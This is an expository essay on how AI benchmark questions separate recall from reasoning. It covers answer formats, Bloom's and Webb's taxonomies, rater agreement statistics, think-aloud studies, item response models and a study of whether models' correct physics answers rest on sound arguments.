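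Recognising an answer and producing one are both ways of retrieving a stored fact, so the difference between them lies within recall. In Balepur and colleagues' question about heat, light and sound, for example, a solver who sees the options can rule out "matter" because sound isn't a substance, and "fuel" because light isn't burned. Removing the options takes away this small opportunity for reasoning and leaves a purer test of memory, because the solver has to produce "energy" unaided.

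Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026) found a much larger contrast in *EduArt*, which tested twelve models on 871 art history questions in seven formats. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% on ordinary multiple choice and 23.9% on filling blanks in a text without a word list. The researchers conclude that having knowledge and being able to use it are distinct capabilities. They may be, but each format had its own questions, and all those outside multiple choice were in Italian, while many of the multiple-choice questions were in English. A statistical adjustment for language, images and model can't make different questions equivalent. After that adjustment, models also had lower odds of filling a blank correctly with a word list than without one, which counts against the researchers' explanation. Marking may be part of the reason, since the researchers required an exact match for words from the list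 but tolerated small differences in words the models produced themselves.

### Questions that need their options

Another part of the fall occurs because some questions are incomplete without their options, whatever the test taker's abilities. "Which of the following is a noble gas?" has one right answer if neon is the only noble gas listed, but several if the options are removed. Options also show how precise an answer needs to be. When Wen and colleagues asked when the Azores were discovered, the pruned model gave the true but vague answer "the 15th century" and got no credit, because the key was "Around 1427".

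Chandak and colleagues first tested answer matching, in which a second model does the marking, on mathematics, then on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. For each of the latter two benchmarks, they had people grade 800 model responses and kept only questions that two graders judged to have a single correct answer and to be specific enough to answer without options. On these questions, good matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did, while multiple-choice results agreed much less well. On the mathematics problems, matching models were almost perfect, but multiple choice reached an agreement of only 0.26 out of 1. In 85% of these discrepancies, multiple choice gave credit for a question the model got wrong when answering without options.

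Markers can grade free answers, but many questions don't work without their options. The filter removed more than half of the questions, and science and mathematics made up a larger share of those that remained. Converting a benchmark this way changes the mix of questions along with the format, and may well raise the share that require calculation. Anyone comparing the old test with the new one could then mistake the effect of different questions for an effect of written answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal avoided this by using every medical question in both formats, but some of the 31-point fall they found probably comes from questions that were unclear without their options.

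### Do written answers reduce the role of recall?

Balepur and colleagues use education research to argue for written answers. They argue that multiple-choice questions mainly test remembering, understanding and applying knowledge, because good ones that require analysis or evaluation are hard to write. Students can also choose the right option without understanding the material well enough to write a correct answer. Balepur and colleagues cite Ozuru and colleagues' finding that readers who already knew more about a passage's subject scored higher on multiple-choice questions about the passage, which suggests that they were using prior knowledge in place of comprehension. These are good reasons to write new questions that require written answers. But Balepur and colleagues also recommend removing the options from existing questions, which changes what is measured much less, since a question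 like "What is the atomic number of magnesium?" tests recall with or without options.

The medical study has the most direct evidence on memory. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the options and asked it to reconstruct the hidden question. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, which suggests that it had seen many of them before. Models scored higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, by 7.4 points when they were given options and by 14.5 points when they had to write their own answers. If written answers made a test less dependent on memory, this advantage should have shrunk rather than grown.

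With four options, guessing alone would shrink a gap of 14.5 points in free answers to about 11 points, which explains roughly half of the difference between 14.5 and 7.4. The rest may arise because options help most when a model has only a vague idea of the answer, and a model that remembers the question needs less of that help. Reconstruction is also an imperfect sign of memory, since a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options, and easy questions may be easier both to reconstruct and to answer. Still, the result does not support the idea that written answers protect a test against item memorisation, since a model that has memorised "214" as the answer to question 9 can write it as easily as select it.

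Switching to short written answers removes lucky guesses, which is worthwhile in itself, but it does not generally make a test less dependent on recall. Calculation questions become better tests of derivation, while factual questions require more memory, so the overall effect depends on how many of each the test contains. A test maker who wants less recall will have to choose different questions.

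## How do educators classify questions by cognitive demand?

Making a test that relies less on recall requires a way to tell which questions need reasoning, and educators have worked on this since the 1950s. They call the kind of thinking a question seems to require its *cognitive demand*. They usually define several levels of thinking and have people sort questions into them. Researchers now sort AI benchmark questions the same way, often using a language model.

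### Bloom's taxonomy

In 1956, the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom and four colleagues published a classification of what teachers want students to be able to do. It has six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. "Knowledge" means remembering what one has learned, and the higher levels mean doing something with it, such as using a rule on a new case or breaking an argument into parts. Each level builds on those below it. *Nationally endorsed learning objectives to improve course design in introductory biology* explains that applying concepts or analysing data usually depends on understanding the underlying facts, which makes this ordering plausible and means that a high-level question still tests memory.

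Lorin Anderson and David Krathwohl, one of Bloom's co-authors, published a revision of Bloom's taxonomy in 2001. They renamed the levels as verbs (remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create) and moved creating to the top. They also added a second dimension for the type of knowledge, which can be factual (terms and single facts), conceptual (theories and relations between ideas), procedural (methods) or metacognitive (what people know about their own thinking). Labelling a question on both dimensions gives 24 possible combinations. Giving the atomic number of magnesium means remembering a fact. Stating the steps of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor means remembering a procedure, and using it on 84 and 60 means applying that procedure.

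Two of the levels, understanding and creating, suit closed-answer tests badly. Understanding includes summarising, which may take little more than memory, but also inferring and comparing, which are reasoning, so the level does not separate recall from reasoning. Creating means producing something new, which a marker with a single accepted answer cannot reward, so even a hard closed-answer test will contain very little of it.

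### Classifying the task or the answer

Bloom's levels describe teaching aims, which teachers normally write with a verb, such as "analyse the causes of the First World War". This has encouraged people to classify questions by their verbs alone, but a student whose teacher dictated four causes can "analyse" them from memory.

Norman Webb, an American education researcher, designed his 1997 Depth of Knowledge scheme to check whether school tests demand as much as the official standards. Level 1 is recall and simple routine procedures. Level 2 requires the student to make some decisions about how to proceed, and level 3 requires planning and justification. Level 4 is an extended investigation, which rarely fits into an examination. Because the levels depend on the whole task, the same verb can appear at several of them. A student can be asked to describe the water cycle as the textbook sets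 it out (level 1), how a coastal climate differs from a desert one (level 2), or an experiment that would settle a disagreement between two explanations (level 3).

Webb and Bloom draw the boundary of recall in different places. For a pupil who has practised Euclid's method, finding a greatest common divisor is a routine procedure, so it belongs at Webb's lowest level. In Bloom's revised taxonomy, the same task is "apply", the third of six levels. An audit could therefore report more or less low-level material in the same test depending on which scheme it used.

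In 1982, John Biggs and Kevin Collis proposed SOLO (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome), which classifies the student's answer rather than the question. Suppose a teacher asks why deserts get cold at night. A *prestructural* answer misses the point, a *unistructural* one gives a single relevant reason, and a *multistructural* one lists several without connecting them. A *relational* answer joins the reasons into an explanation, and an *extended abstract* answer extends that explanation to a new case, such as the night side of the Moon. Two students can reach different levels on the same question, so SOLO allows for the fact that the thinking depends on the solver. But a bare "12" has no structure to classify, so SOLO can only be used on closed-answer questions if the solver shows some working.

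### Hard questions that only need memory

Cognitive demand differs from difficulty, which testers usually measure by the share of people who get a question wrong. Most people don't know what year the Habsburgs and the Ottomans signed the Peace of Zsitvatorok (1606), but answering takes only recall. Nearly everyone can work out who is youngest if Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cy, although this takes a small inference.

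A test maker can make questions harder without requiring a different kind of thinking. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) gives the example of putting ten simple additions into one question and requiring all ten to be right. A pupil who gets each sum right 95% of the time will get the whole question right only about 60% of the time, even though each sum is as simple as before.

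### Getting raters to agree

Educators start with a codebook that defines each level and gives examples, and they have to interpret those definitions for each new subject. *Designing life science assessments in the era of generative artificial intelligence* uses the Blooming Biology Tool, which describes the "analyse" level in terms of interpreting data and selecting the best conclusion. For their own worksheets, the researchers took this to mean choosing the best experimental technique for a question within the limits of the set-up.

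The raters then practise on sample questions and discuss their differences until they interpret the codebook the same way. Next, each rater labels the real questions alone, because people who can see a colleague's label tend to adopt it. The researchers compute how often these independent labels agree, and then the raters settle their disputes by discussion or by calling in another person. Agreement measured after the discussion would be close to perfect and therefore uninformative.

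Simple percentages of agreement are misleading because raters will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. In this invented example, two raters sort 100 questions:

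| | Rater B: recall | Rater B: reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: recall | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Rater A: reasoning | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 80 questions, so *p*ₒ = 0.80. Each rater uses "recall" 60% of the time. If they assigned labels at random at these rates, they would both choose "recall" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the questions and "reasoning" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so *p*ₑ = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58, which researchers commonly describe as moderate agreement. For ordered levels such as Bloom's, weighted kappa penalises confusing neighbouring levels less than confusing distant ones.

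A high kappa shows only that the raters apply the codebook the same way. They may all make the same mistake, such as labeling every long question as reasoning.

### Examinations in introductory biology

In 2010, Momsen and colleagues published an audit of introductory biology courses in the United States. They assigned Bloom levels to 9,713 assessment items from 44 instructors and found that 93% of the items were at level 1 or 2. *What Counts in General Chemistry?* describes the audit as the most comprehensive study of its kind in college science that its authors know of.

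This is strong evidence that biology examinations ask for little analysis, but the share of questions that need only recall is probably below 93%, since that figure includes level 2, comprehension. Some questions rated above level 2 may also need only recall, because an outside rater can't see which applications a class has already practised. The 44 instructors had all joined a professional development workshop, so they were not a random sample. Simple agreement between raters is a weak measure of reliability when almost all the items fall in one category, because two raters who each labelled 93% of the items "low" at random would agree on about 87% of them.

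*Biology exams rarely use visual models to engage higher-order cognitive skills* also found that most introductory exams mainly test lower-order skills. Items with a visual model, such as a diagram of a process, were slightly more likely to require higher-order thinking, but many asked only for recall. Question format probably does not fully explain such results. In the study of learning objectives in introductory biology, instructors were much more likely to call an objective essential if it concerned lower-order skills, so exams may focus on these skills partly because they are what instructors want beginners to learn.

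### Bloom levels for AI benchmarks

In *From Remembering to Metacognition*, Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025) similarly audited 23 AI benchmarks using the revised taxonomy, including MMLU, GSM8K, Humanity's Last Exam, and tests of programming and common sense. A language model, CompassJudger-32B, labeled each question with one cognitive level and one type of knowledge. They concluded that most benchmarks concentrate on remembering and understanding, and that few questions test evaluating, creating or metacognitive knowledge.

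The researchers compared 800 of the model's labels with those of two other language models and three human experts, and reported agreement of at least 90% in every group of benchmarks. But they counted labels up to one level apart as agreeing. Under this rule, someone who picks among the six levels at random would agree with an evenly spread set of labels 44% of the time. Someone who always answers "understand" would count as agreeing with the experts on every question they place at "remember", "understand" or "apply", the three lowest levels. The check therefore can't show whether the model separates recall from reasoning, which is the distinction that matters most here.

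The instructions also told the labelling model not to solve the questions. This saves computing time, but whether a question needs several steps is often clear only to someone who has tried to solve it. One published example describes a teacher who has developed a class curriculum on interpersonal relationships and asks which role of a teacher this demonstrates. The model wrongly labelled the question "creating" because designing a curriculum is creative work. The teacher in the question did that work, and the test taker only has to recognise a description of it among the options.

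Zhang and colleagues present the distribution of levels as radar charts, along with indices of how evenly each benchmark covers the categories. One index runs from 0, when all questions fall into a single category, to 1, when they are spread evenly. Humanity's Last Exam has the highest value, 0.67, and GSM8K the lowest, 0.21. Zhang and colleagues treat evenness as a virtue, but it doesn't show which categories a benchmark covers. GSM8K's low value is expected because its problems are all much alike, but a test made up entirely of hard derivations would also get a low value. Their account of the type of knowledge is also inconsistent, since in their results they describe procedural knowledge as strongly represented, and in their conclusion they list it among the neglected types.

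The broad conclusion that benchmarks contain few tasks at the top of the taxonomy is plausible, partly because closed-answer questions exclude most tasks that require creating something. But the labels are too rough to estimate how much of any benchmark is recall.

### Splitting medical questions in two

Sorting questions into two classes is easier to check than sorting them into six. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, PubMedBERT, to classify questions as reasoning or knowledge. They used questions from MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark in which experts had labelled 1,861 questions as reasoning and 589 as knowledge. On 100 questions the model had not seen, half of each kind, it matched the experts' labels on 81. A medical expert who labelled the same 100 questions independently matched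 them on 79.

The original labels are split evenly, so chance agreement is exactly 50% no matter how the second rater splits the questions. Kappa is therefore 0.62 for the classifier and 0.58 for the medical expert, about the same as in the invented table above. The classifier matches the original labels as well as the expert does, but the expert and the original raters disagree on about one question in five. This disagreement probably comes more from the difficulty of the task than from carelessness.

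Thapa and colleagues found that a much cruder rule, using only the number of words in a question, did nearly as well, predicting the label with 72% accuracy. Reasoning questions in medicine tend to describe a patient at length, so length is a reasonable clue. But a classifier may come to depend on it and mislabel long case histories that ask only for a simple fact, or short questions that require reasoning.

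When Thapa and colleagues applied the classifier to 11 medical benchmarks, it labelled 32.8% of the questions as mainly reasoning. They had an expert label 100 questions from outside MedXpertQA, 50 from each of the classifier's two groups, and the expert agreed with 85 of the classifier's labels. If the sample was typical, this expert would put the share of reasoning questions at about 38% if the 15 disagreements were divided equally between the groups, 23% if they were all in the reasoning group, and 53% if they were all in the other group. It is fairly safe to conclude that these benchmarks contain a great deal of factual recall, but the 32.8% figure is more precise than this check can support.

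The classification of some examples is debatable. One of the knowledge questions asks why genetic drift matters less in human evolution now than it did twenty thousand years ago. A student may have read the answer, but can also derive it from the facts that chance has more effect in small populations and that the human population has grown. One of the reasoning questions describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a plough tractor and is pale, sweating and wheezing, with narrow pupils. A medical student might reason from these signs to pesticide poisoning and then to a treatment, while an experienced emergency doctor may recognise the combination at once. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians often match symptoms to familiar patterns without testing hypotheses, and a language model trained on thousands of case reports may do much the same.

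Models did score differently on the two groups. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, answered 56.9% of the knowledge questions correctly and 44.8% of the reasoning questions. This doesn't establish that the model is worse at reasoning, because the facts and the inferences may not be equally hard, as with the two halves of HLE-Diamond. The two groups also draw on the 11 benchmarks in different proportions, and some benchmarks are harder than others. An experiment by Thapa and colleagues was more telling. They began each model's response with a wrong answer and an expression of doubt, then let it continue. The score of MedReason, another medical model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%, and across models the falls were larger on reasoning questions. The labels therefore separate questions on which models respond differently to this kind of pressure, though the exact reason for the difference is unclear.

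### Rating several demands at once

The medical labels assign each question to one class, although most hard questions require both knowledge and reasoning. Zhou and colleagues instead rate every question on 18 separate scales. Eleven cover general abilities, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and forming abstractions. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and of everyday life. The remaining two are *volume*, which depends on how long a competent person would need to answer, and *atypicality*, which measures how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, tests or websites. An additional figure, *unguessability*, is how often a guesser would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

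Ratings run from 0, where the question doesn't require the ability, to 5 or above. Each level has a written definition and three examples. A question about where a character will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. The endiandric acid question from Humanity's Last Exam could receive high ratings for both knowledge and reasoning.

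Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced almost 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample. The researchers measured agreement with an index that compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected from random ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is a common threshold. Agreement among the five people ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the scales and averaged 0.83. They then settled on joint ratings over several rounds of revision, and GPT-4o's agreement with these averaged 0.86. Unlike kappa, this index does not adjust for how often each level occurs, so it can be high on a scale where nearly every question deserves the same rating.

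Some disagreements between the human panel and GPT-4o were still large. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) lists a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation. The panel rated its demand for applied science at 0, while GPT-4o rated it at 4, near the top of the scale. They probably disagreed about whether embryology is an applied or a natural science, since a gap this large is unlikely to reflect different views of the question's difficulty.

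The ratings can explain otherwise confusing scores. The *Nature* version of *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) compares four benchmarks used to test reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH (a set of competition problems), 59.1% on the science questions of GPQA, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy competition problems, but the model did slightly worse on it. The ratings suggest this is because GPQA also requires considerable knowledge of natural and applied science.

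Zhou and colleagues then asked whether benchmarks measure what their makers say they measure. They required a benchmark to have a wide range of demand on the abilities it was meant to test, with an average of at least 2, and an average below 2 on everything else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. For example, a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning varied mainly in the knowledge of applied and social science it required. But the conditions are strict. A mathematics test made up entirely of very hard problems would fail because its demands don't vary, and ratings for logical reasoning and abstraction are so closely correlated that a test of one will almost inevitably demand the other.

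### Do levels written for pupils apply to language models?

One objection to all these audits is that Bloom and his successors had human learners in mind, who generally have to remember a rule before they can apply it and who find analysis harder than recitation. A language model may show the opposite pattern, or its abilities may not form a hierarchy at all. If so, classifying a question as "high-level" describes what it demands of pupils but not what it demands of the model.

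Zhang and colleagues' results give the objection some support. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions for each level, many of which language models had helped to write. Before further training, it scored 81% on each of the three lowest levels, 76% on analysing, 68% on evaluating and 77% on creating. Scores were lower in the upper half of the taxonomy than in the lower half, but the model did as well on applying as on remembering, and it scored higher on creating, supposedly the highest level, than on the two levels beneath it.

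If a rating describes something that makes questions harder for a model, it should help predict which questions the model gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 models. For each model, they trained a statistical predictor on the ratings of some questions and the model's results on them, then used it to estimate the model's chance of success on other questions. They paired each question the model got right with each one it got wrong, and measured how often the predictor had given the higher chance of success to the one it got right. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The table shows averages over the 15 models, weighted by their accuracy.

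| Ratings used | Questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Bloom level | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| One overall rating of difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Bloom level and overall difficulty | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Bloom levels predict success only weakly, and less well than simply asking GPT-4o to rate an item's difficulty from 1 to 5. For o1, OpenAI's first large reasoning model, Bloom levels had no predictive value on new benchmarks, with a score of 0.50. The objection is therefore largely right about Bloom's taxonomy.

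It is less successful against the demand scales. On familiar tasks, the scales predicted as well as a language model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the full text of the questions, and on new tasks they did slightly better. *Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses 16 of the scales to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark. But comparing 19 numbers with a single Bloom level favors the scales, and their advantage over the overall difficulty rating shrinks from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on new benchmarks. Much of their predictive power on unfamiliar material seems to come from measuring how hard a question is in general.

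Successful prediction also doesn't prove that a scale measures the ability in its name. The number of words in a medical question predicts its label, though length isn't a kind of thinking, and a rating for "logical reasoning" could predict well partly because of a similar clue. Unguessability, which describes the answer options, and a scale for recognising the limits of one's knowledge were among the most useful ratings for OpenAI's models. Logical reasoning came second for Meta's Llama models and fifth for OpenAI's, but didn't reach the top ten for the small DeepSeek models trained to reason at length, where knowledge of natural science came fourth. Perhaps those models reason well enough that missing facts cause more of their failures. But the closely related scale for abstraction came third, and logical reasoning may have ranked lower because abstraction already provided much of the same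 information. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence of how a solver reaches an answer, which ratings of the question can't provide.

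## How can one check that a question calls for reasoning?

A label such as "analyse" or "reasoning" is a hypothesis about how people or models will answer the question. The lift puzzle may call for reasoning from most solvers, but not from those who remember the snail in the well. Raters who look only at the question can't tell which kind of solver will answer it, so testing the label requires looking at the solvers.

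### What the testing standards ask for

The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* lists five sources of evidence for an interpretation of test scores: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and consequences of testing (Sireci and Benítez, 2023, *Evidence for Test Validation*). Experts' judgements of what a question demands, including Bloom labels, are evidence about content. A *response process* is what a test taker does to arrive at an answer, and evidence about it has to come from people taking the test.

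*Validity evidence based on response processes* (Padilla and Benítez, 2014) reports that the 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* was the first to treat response processes as a separate source of evidence. When an interpretation rests on a premise about test takers' psychological processes, Standard 1.8 of that edition requires theoretical or empirical evidence for the premise. Anyone who reports a score as a measure of reasoning relies on such a premise. *Evidence based on Response Processes*, a training slide from the National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees the main national survey of American pupils' achievement, applies the rule to this case. Test makers who claim to measure higher-level thinking need to show that people answering the test are "not just recalling something from memory".

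Test makers seldom check whether a question calls for reasoning. Padilla and Benítez cite a 2007 review in which only 1.8% of papers on validity studied response processes, and their search of the literature since 1999 found 63 such studies, most about health questionnaires. They partly blame the *Standards* for giving little advice on how to collect the evidence. Zumbo, Maddox and Care add that assessment researchers disagree about what response-process data consist of.

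*Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* (Ercikan and Pellegrino, 2017) lists spoken thoughts, eye movements, response times and click logs as evidence of how people answer questions. Some of these records are useful only for narrow questions. For example, the makers of a Massachusetts test for adult learners used response times to check whether people were guessing without reading the questions. Answering a long calculation in three seconds suggests a guess or a memory, but someone who takes three minutes could be working out the answer or trying to remember a half-forgotten fact. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know what the person was thinking.

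### Running a think-aloud study

In a think-aloud study, people say what is going through their minds as they work. *New Directions in Assessing Historical Thinking* describes one with 35 pupils in grade 11, who took between 48 and 118 minutes each in empty classrooms after school. If a pupil fell silent, the researcher said only "Remember to think aloud." The researcher waited until afterwards to ask about anything pupils had not explained about how they understood a question or reached an answer. Asking them to justify each step while they worked could have prompted reasoning that would not otherwise have happened.

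Researchers then transcribe the recordings and divide them into passages, and coders give each passage a category from a codebook. For the lift puzzle, "each round gains three floors, but it doesn't come down at the end" would count as deriving a method, and "this is the snail again" as recalling one. Just saying "twelve" gives the coder very little evidence of how the pupil got the answer. Ideally, coders don't know which label the question writer chose, and two of them code some of the transcripts independently so the researchers can calculate kappa. Finally, the researchers count the categories, as in *Thinking differently* (2021), where 21 medical students described how they had answered eight questions with options and eight that required a very short written answer.

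With this method, people can report the intermediate steps they are aware of, but a remembered answer often comes to mind with no steps to report, and the result of a well-practised inference can too. If coders treat every quick, unexplained answer as recall, they will count some fast reasoning as memory. People's later explanations can also be reconstructions of what they think they must have done, much as Claude described carrying the one when it had added the numbers a different way.

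### What pupils and doctors did

Gierl (1997), in *Comparing Cognitive Representations of Test Developers and Students on a Mathematics Test*, tested whether Bloom's taxonomy helps question writers anticipate pupils' thinking. Thirty Grade 7 pupils thought aloud while solving problems from a large-scale mathematics test, and Gierl classified their thinking with a coding system based on the taxonomy. The pupils' thinking matched what the writers had expected 53.7% of the time.

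Some of those matches would have happened by chance. If the writers' expectations and the pupils' codes had each been spread evenly over three levels, chance would have produced 33% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.31. With two evenly used levels, kappa would be only 0.07. But coding mistakes could have lowered the agreement, so the writers may have predicted somewhat better than the figure suggests.

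Any writer's accuracy is also limited when pupils answer the same question in different ways. If 60% of a class derives an answer and 40% remembers it, a single label can be right for at most 60% of the class. Gierl found that the match between the labels and the processes pupils used differed between high and low achievers, as one would expect if they tend to solve the same problem in different ways. It also differed between the two areas of mathematics on the test. The writers had planned the test as a grid of topics and cognitive levels, assuming that the two were independent, but Gierl's statistical analysis showed that they were not. He concluded that the taxonomy is not an accurate guide to the processes pupils use. A study of thirty pupils and one test can't settle this for every subject, but it is a reason for caution about audits such as Zhang and colleagues', which checked Bloom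 labels only against other raters.

*Do short cases elicit different thinking processes than factual knowledge questions do?* (Schuwirth, Verheggen and colleagues, 2001) gave a more encouraging result for question writers. The researchers had 20 general practitioners and 20 students think aloud while working through short clinical cases and matched factual questions. They analysed the transcripts for five things: length, immediate answers, rereading of the information given, the order of that rereading, and the type of consideration the solver weighed. A consideration could be a plain true-or-false judgement or what they called a *vector*, which has a direction and a size. For example, "Diabetes is a risk factor for heart disease" is true or false, while "Her age makes a heart attack a bit less likely, but the pain in her arm makes it much more likely" contains two vectors.

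The factual questions mainly led to true-or-false considerations, while the cases mainly led to vectors. The cases also produced longer transcripts, though this is weaker evidence because a case gives people more to talk about. Schuwirth and colleagues concluded that short cases prompt thinking that better represents problem-solving ability. This supports the common view among medical examiners that a question about a patient tests something different from a question about a fact, even when both have short answers.

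But the general practitioners gave an immediate response twice as often as the students. The students reread more of the information and took it in the order it appeared, while the doctors rearranged the details of the cases. The doctors' quick answers may have come from recognising a familiar type of patient, like the emergency doctor faced with pesticide poisoning. Evidence about how one group thinks therefore does not necessarily apply to another, let alone to a language model.

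### Predicting difficulty from the steps

Think-aloud studies take too long to cover a test with thousands of questions, but the psychologist Susan Embretson developed an approach that can use ordinary scores. In 1983 she separated two parts of construct validity. One is how test scores correlate with other measures. The other, *construct representation*, is an account of the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to answer the questions. If such an account correctly describes the steps that make a question hard, it should predict which questions people find hardest, and researchers can test this against ordinary scores.

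The *linear logistic test model*, which the Austrian psychologist Gerhard Fischer published in 1973, turns this into a calculation. It belongs to item response theory, a family of models that predict correct answers from a person's ability and the properties of each item. The probability that person *p* answers item *i* correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θₚ − βᵢ))),

where θₚ is the person's ability and βᵢ is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is one half. In most such models each item has its own separately estimated difficulty. Fischer's model builds the difficulty out of steps:

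βᵢ = *c* + *q*ᵢ₁η₁ + *q*ᵢ₂η₂ + …

Here *q*ᵢ₁ is the number of times item *i* requires the first kind of step, η₁ is how much each such step adds to the difficulty, and *c* is a constant.

In this invented example, pupils solve word problems that require them to choose and carry out arithmetic operations and convert units. The percentages are for pupils of average ability (θ = 0).

| Problem | Operations | Conversions | Pupils who succeed | Difficulty β |
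|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 77% | −1.2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 60% | −0.4 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 55% | −0.2 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 29% (predicted) | 0.9 (predicted) |

Problem B has one more operation than A and is 0.8 harder, so an operation adds 0.8. Problem C has two more conversions than A and is 1.0 harder, so a conversion adds 0.5. The constant is then −1.2 − 0.8 = −2.0. For problem D, the model predicts a difficulty of −2.0 + 3 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9, so about 29% of average pupils should solve it. If roughly that many do, the result supports the account of the steps. If 70% solve it, the prediction has failed, perhaps because the pupils have seen the problem in a textbook or because its numbers allow a shortcut that skips two of the operations. A real study would use many more problems than kinds of step, and would measure how much of the variation in difficulty the steps explain.

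To separate recall from reasoning, one can add the obscurity of the facts a question requires as a further source of difficulty. If obscurity explained nearly all the differences in difficulty between questions and the number of inferences explained almost none, it would be hard to defend the test as a measure of differences in reasoning. Zhou and colleagues similarly predict AI models' success from ratings of what questions demand, though their ratings describe broad abilities rather than particular steps.

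A successful prediction is weaker evidence than a failed one. Problems with more operations are usually longer, so a model based only on word count might predict their difficulty equally well. The method also assumes that each step adds the same amount of difficulty wherever it occurs, and that everyone solves the problems in the same way, which Gierl's pupils give some reason to doubt. It can't be applied to a language model that answers every school word problem correctly, because there are then no differences in difficulty to explain.

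### Right answers and wrong arguments in physics

Language models usually write out their working, so researchers have something like a think-aloud transcript for every answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) used this working to examine physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They mainly studied whether AI models can check one another's reasoning, but they first had to find questions that required reasoning and then establish where each solution went wrong.

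Yeadon and colleagues started with 228 questions in physics and related fields and kept the 178 without images. They then dropped the multiple-choice questions to make lucky guesses less likely, which left 144. They removed 45 of these (31%) because they did not need multi-step physical reasoning, such as questions asking for the exponents on particular terms in little-known theories. The 31% is only a rough estimate of the share that tested recall, since a question that takes a single calculation would also be removed, and they judged the questions by reading them.

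They reviewed the remaining 99 and found that 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. HLE's difficulty filter probably helped such questions stay in the dataset. They set aside 9 questions to practise their grading method and dropped 11 more during the main grading. Some of the 11 were inconsistent, and others had several defensible answers. One asked about metal fatigue but left the solver to choose a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer was based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model could reason correctly and still be marked wrong. This left 79 questions, 14 of them with corrected answers.

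Three leading models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each solved every question once in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. Graders then judged separately whether the final answer was correct and which step, if any, first stated something false. Abandoning an approach or leaving out a proof did not count as an error, but any false statement did, even if the model later corrected it. Many of the errors counted therefore had no effect on the final answer.

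Even experts who can see the full working find it much harder to judge an argument than a final answer. Physicists graded 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 graded all 237 through a debate in which they criticised each other's findings. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. For the solutions that both sides had graded, they agreed on whether the final answer was correct 95.6% of the time and on whether there was any error 79.3% of the time. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time, though random choice would have given about 15%.

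| Result | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Right answer, no error found | 130 |
| Right answer, with an error in the working | 24 |
| Wrong answer | 83 |

So 24 of the 154 right answers, or 16%, came with an error. Most of these errors did not undermine the argument for the answer. Eight were in lines of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that were too small or too remote to change the result. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions, about 1% of the right answers.

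Both of those models made a mistake but reached the right answer by luck. Part of one question asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model argued that the amplitude goes down and answered "down". The frequency also goes down, because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many of a set of values lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that two of them were identical, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Its count was still right because both are below 14.

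For these questions, a right answer was therefore good evidence that the model could write an argument supporting it. The true rate of failed arguments could be a few times higher, because the estimate rests on only two cases and the graders knew the reference answers, which may have made them less suspicious of solutions with the right answer. The result also depends on filtering out multiple-choice questions, which would have let in more lucky guesses, and recall questions, which would have let in answers that need no argument.

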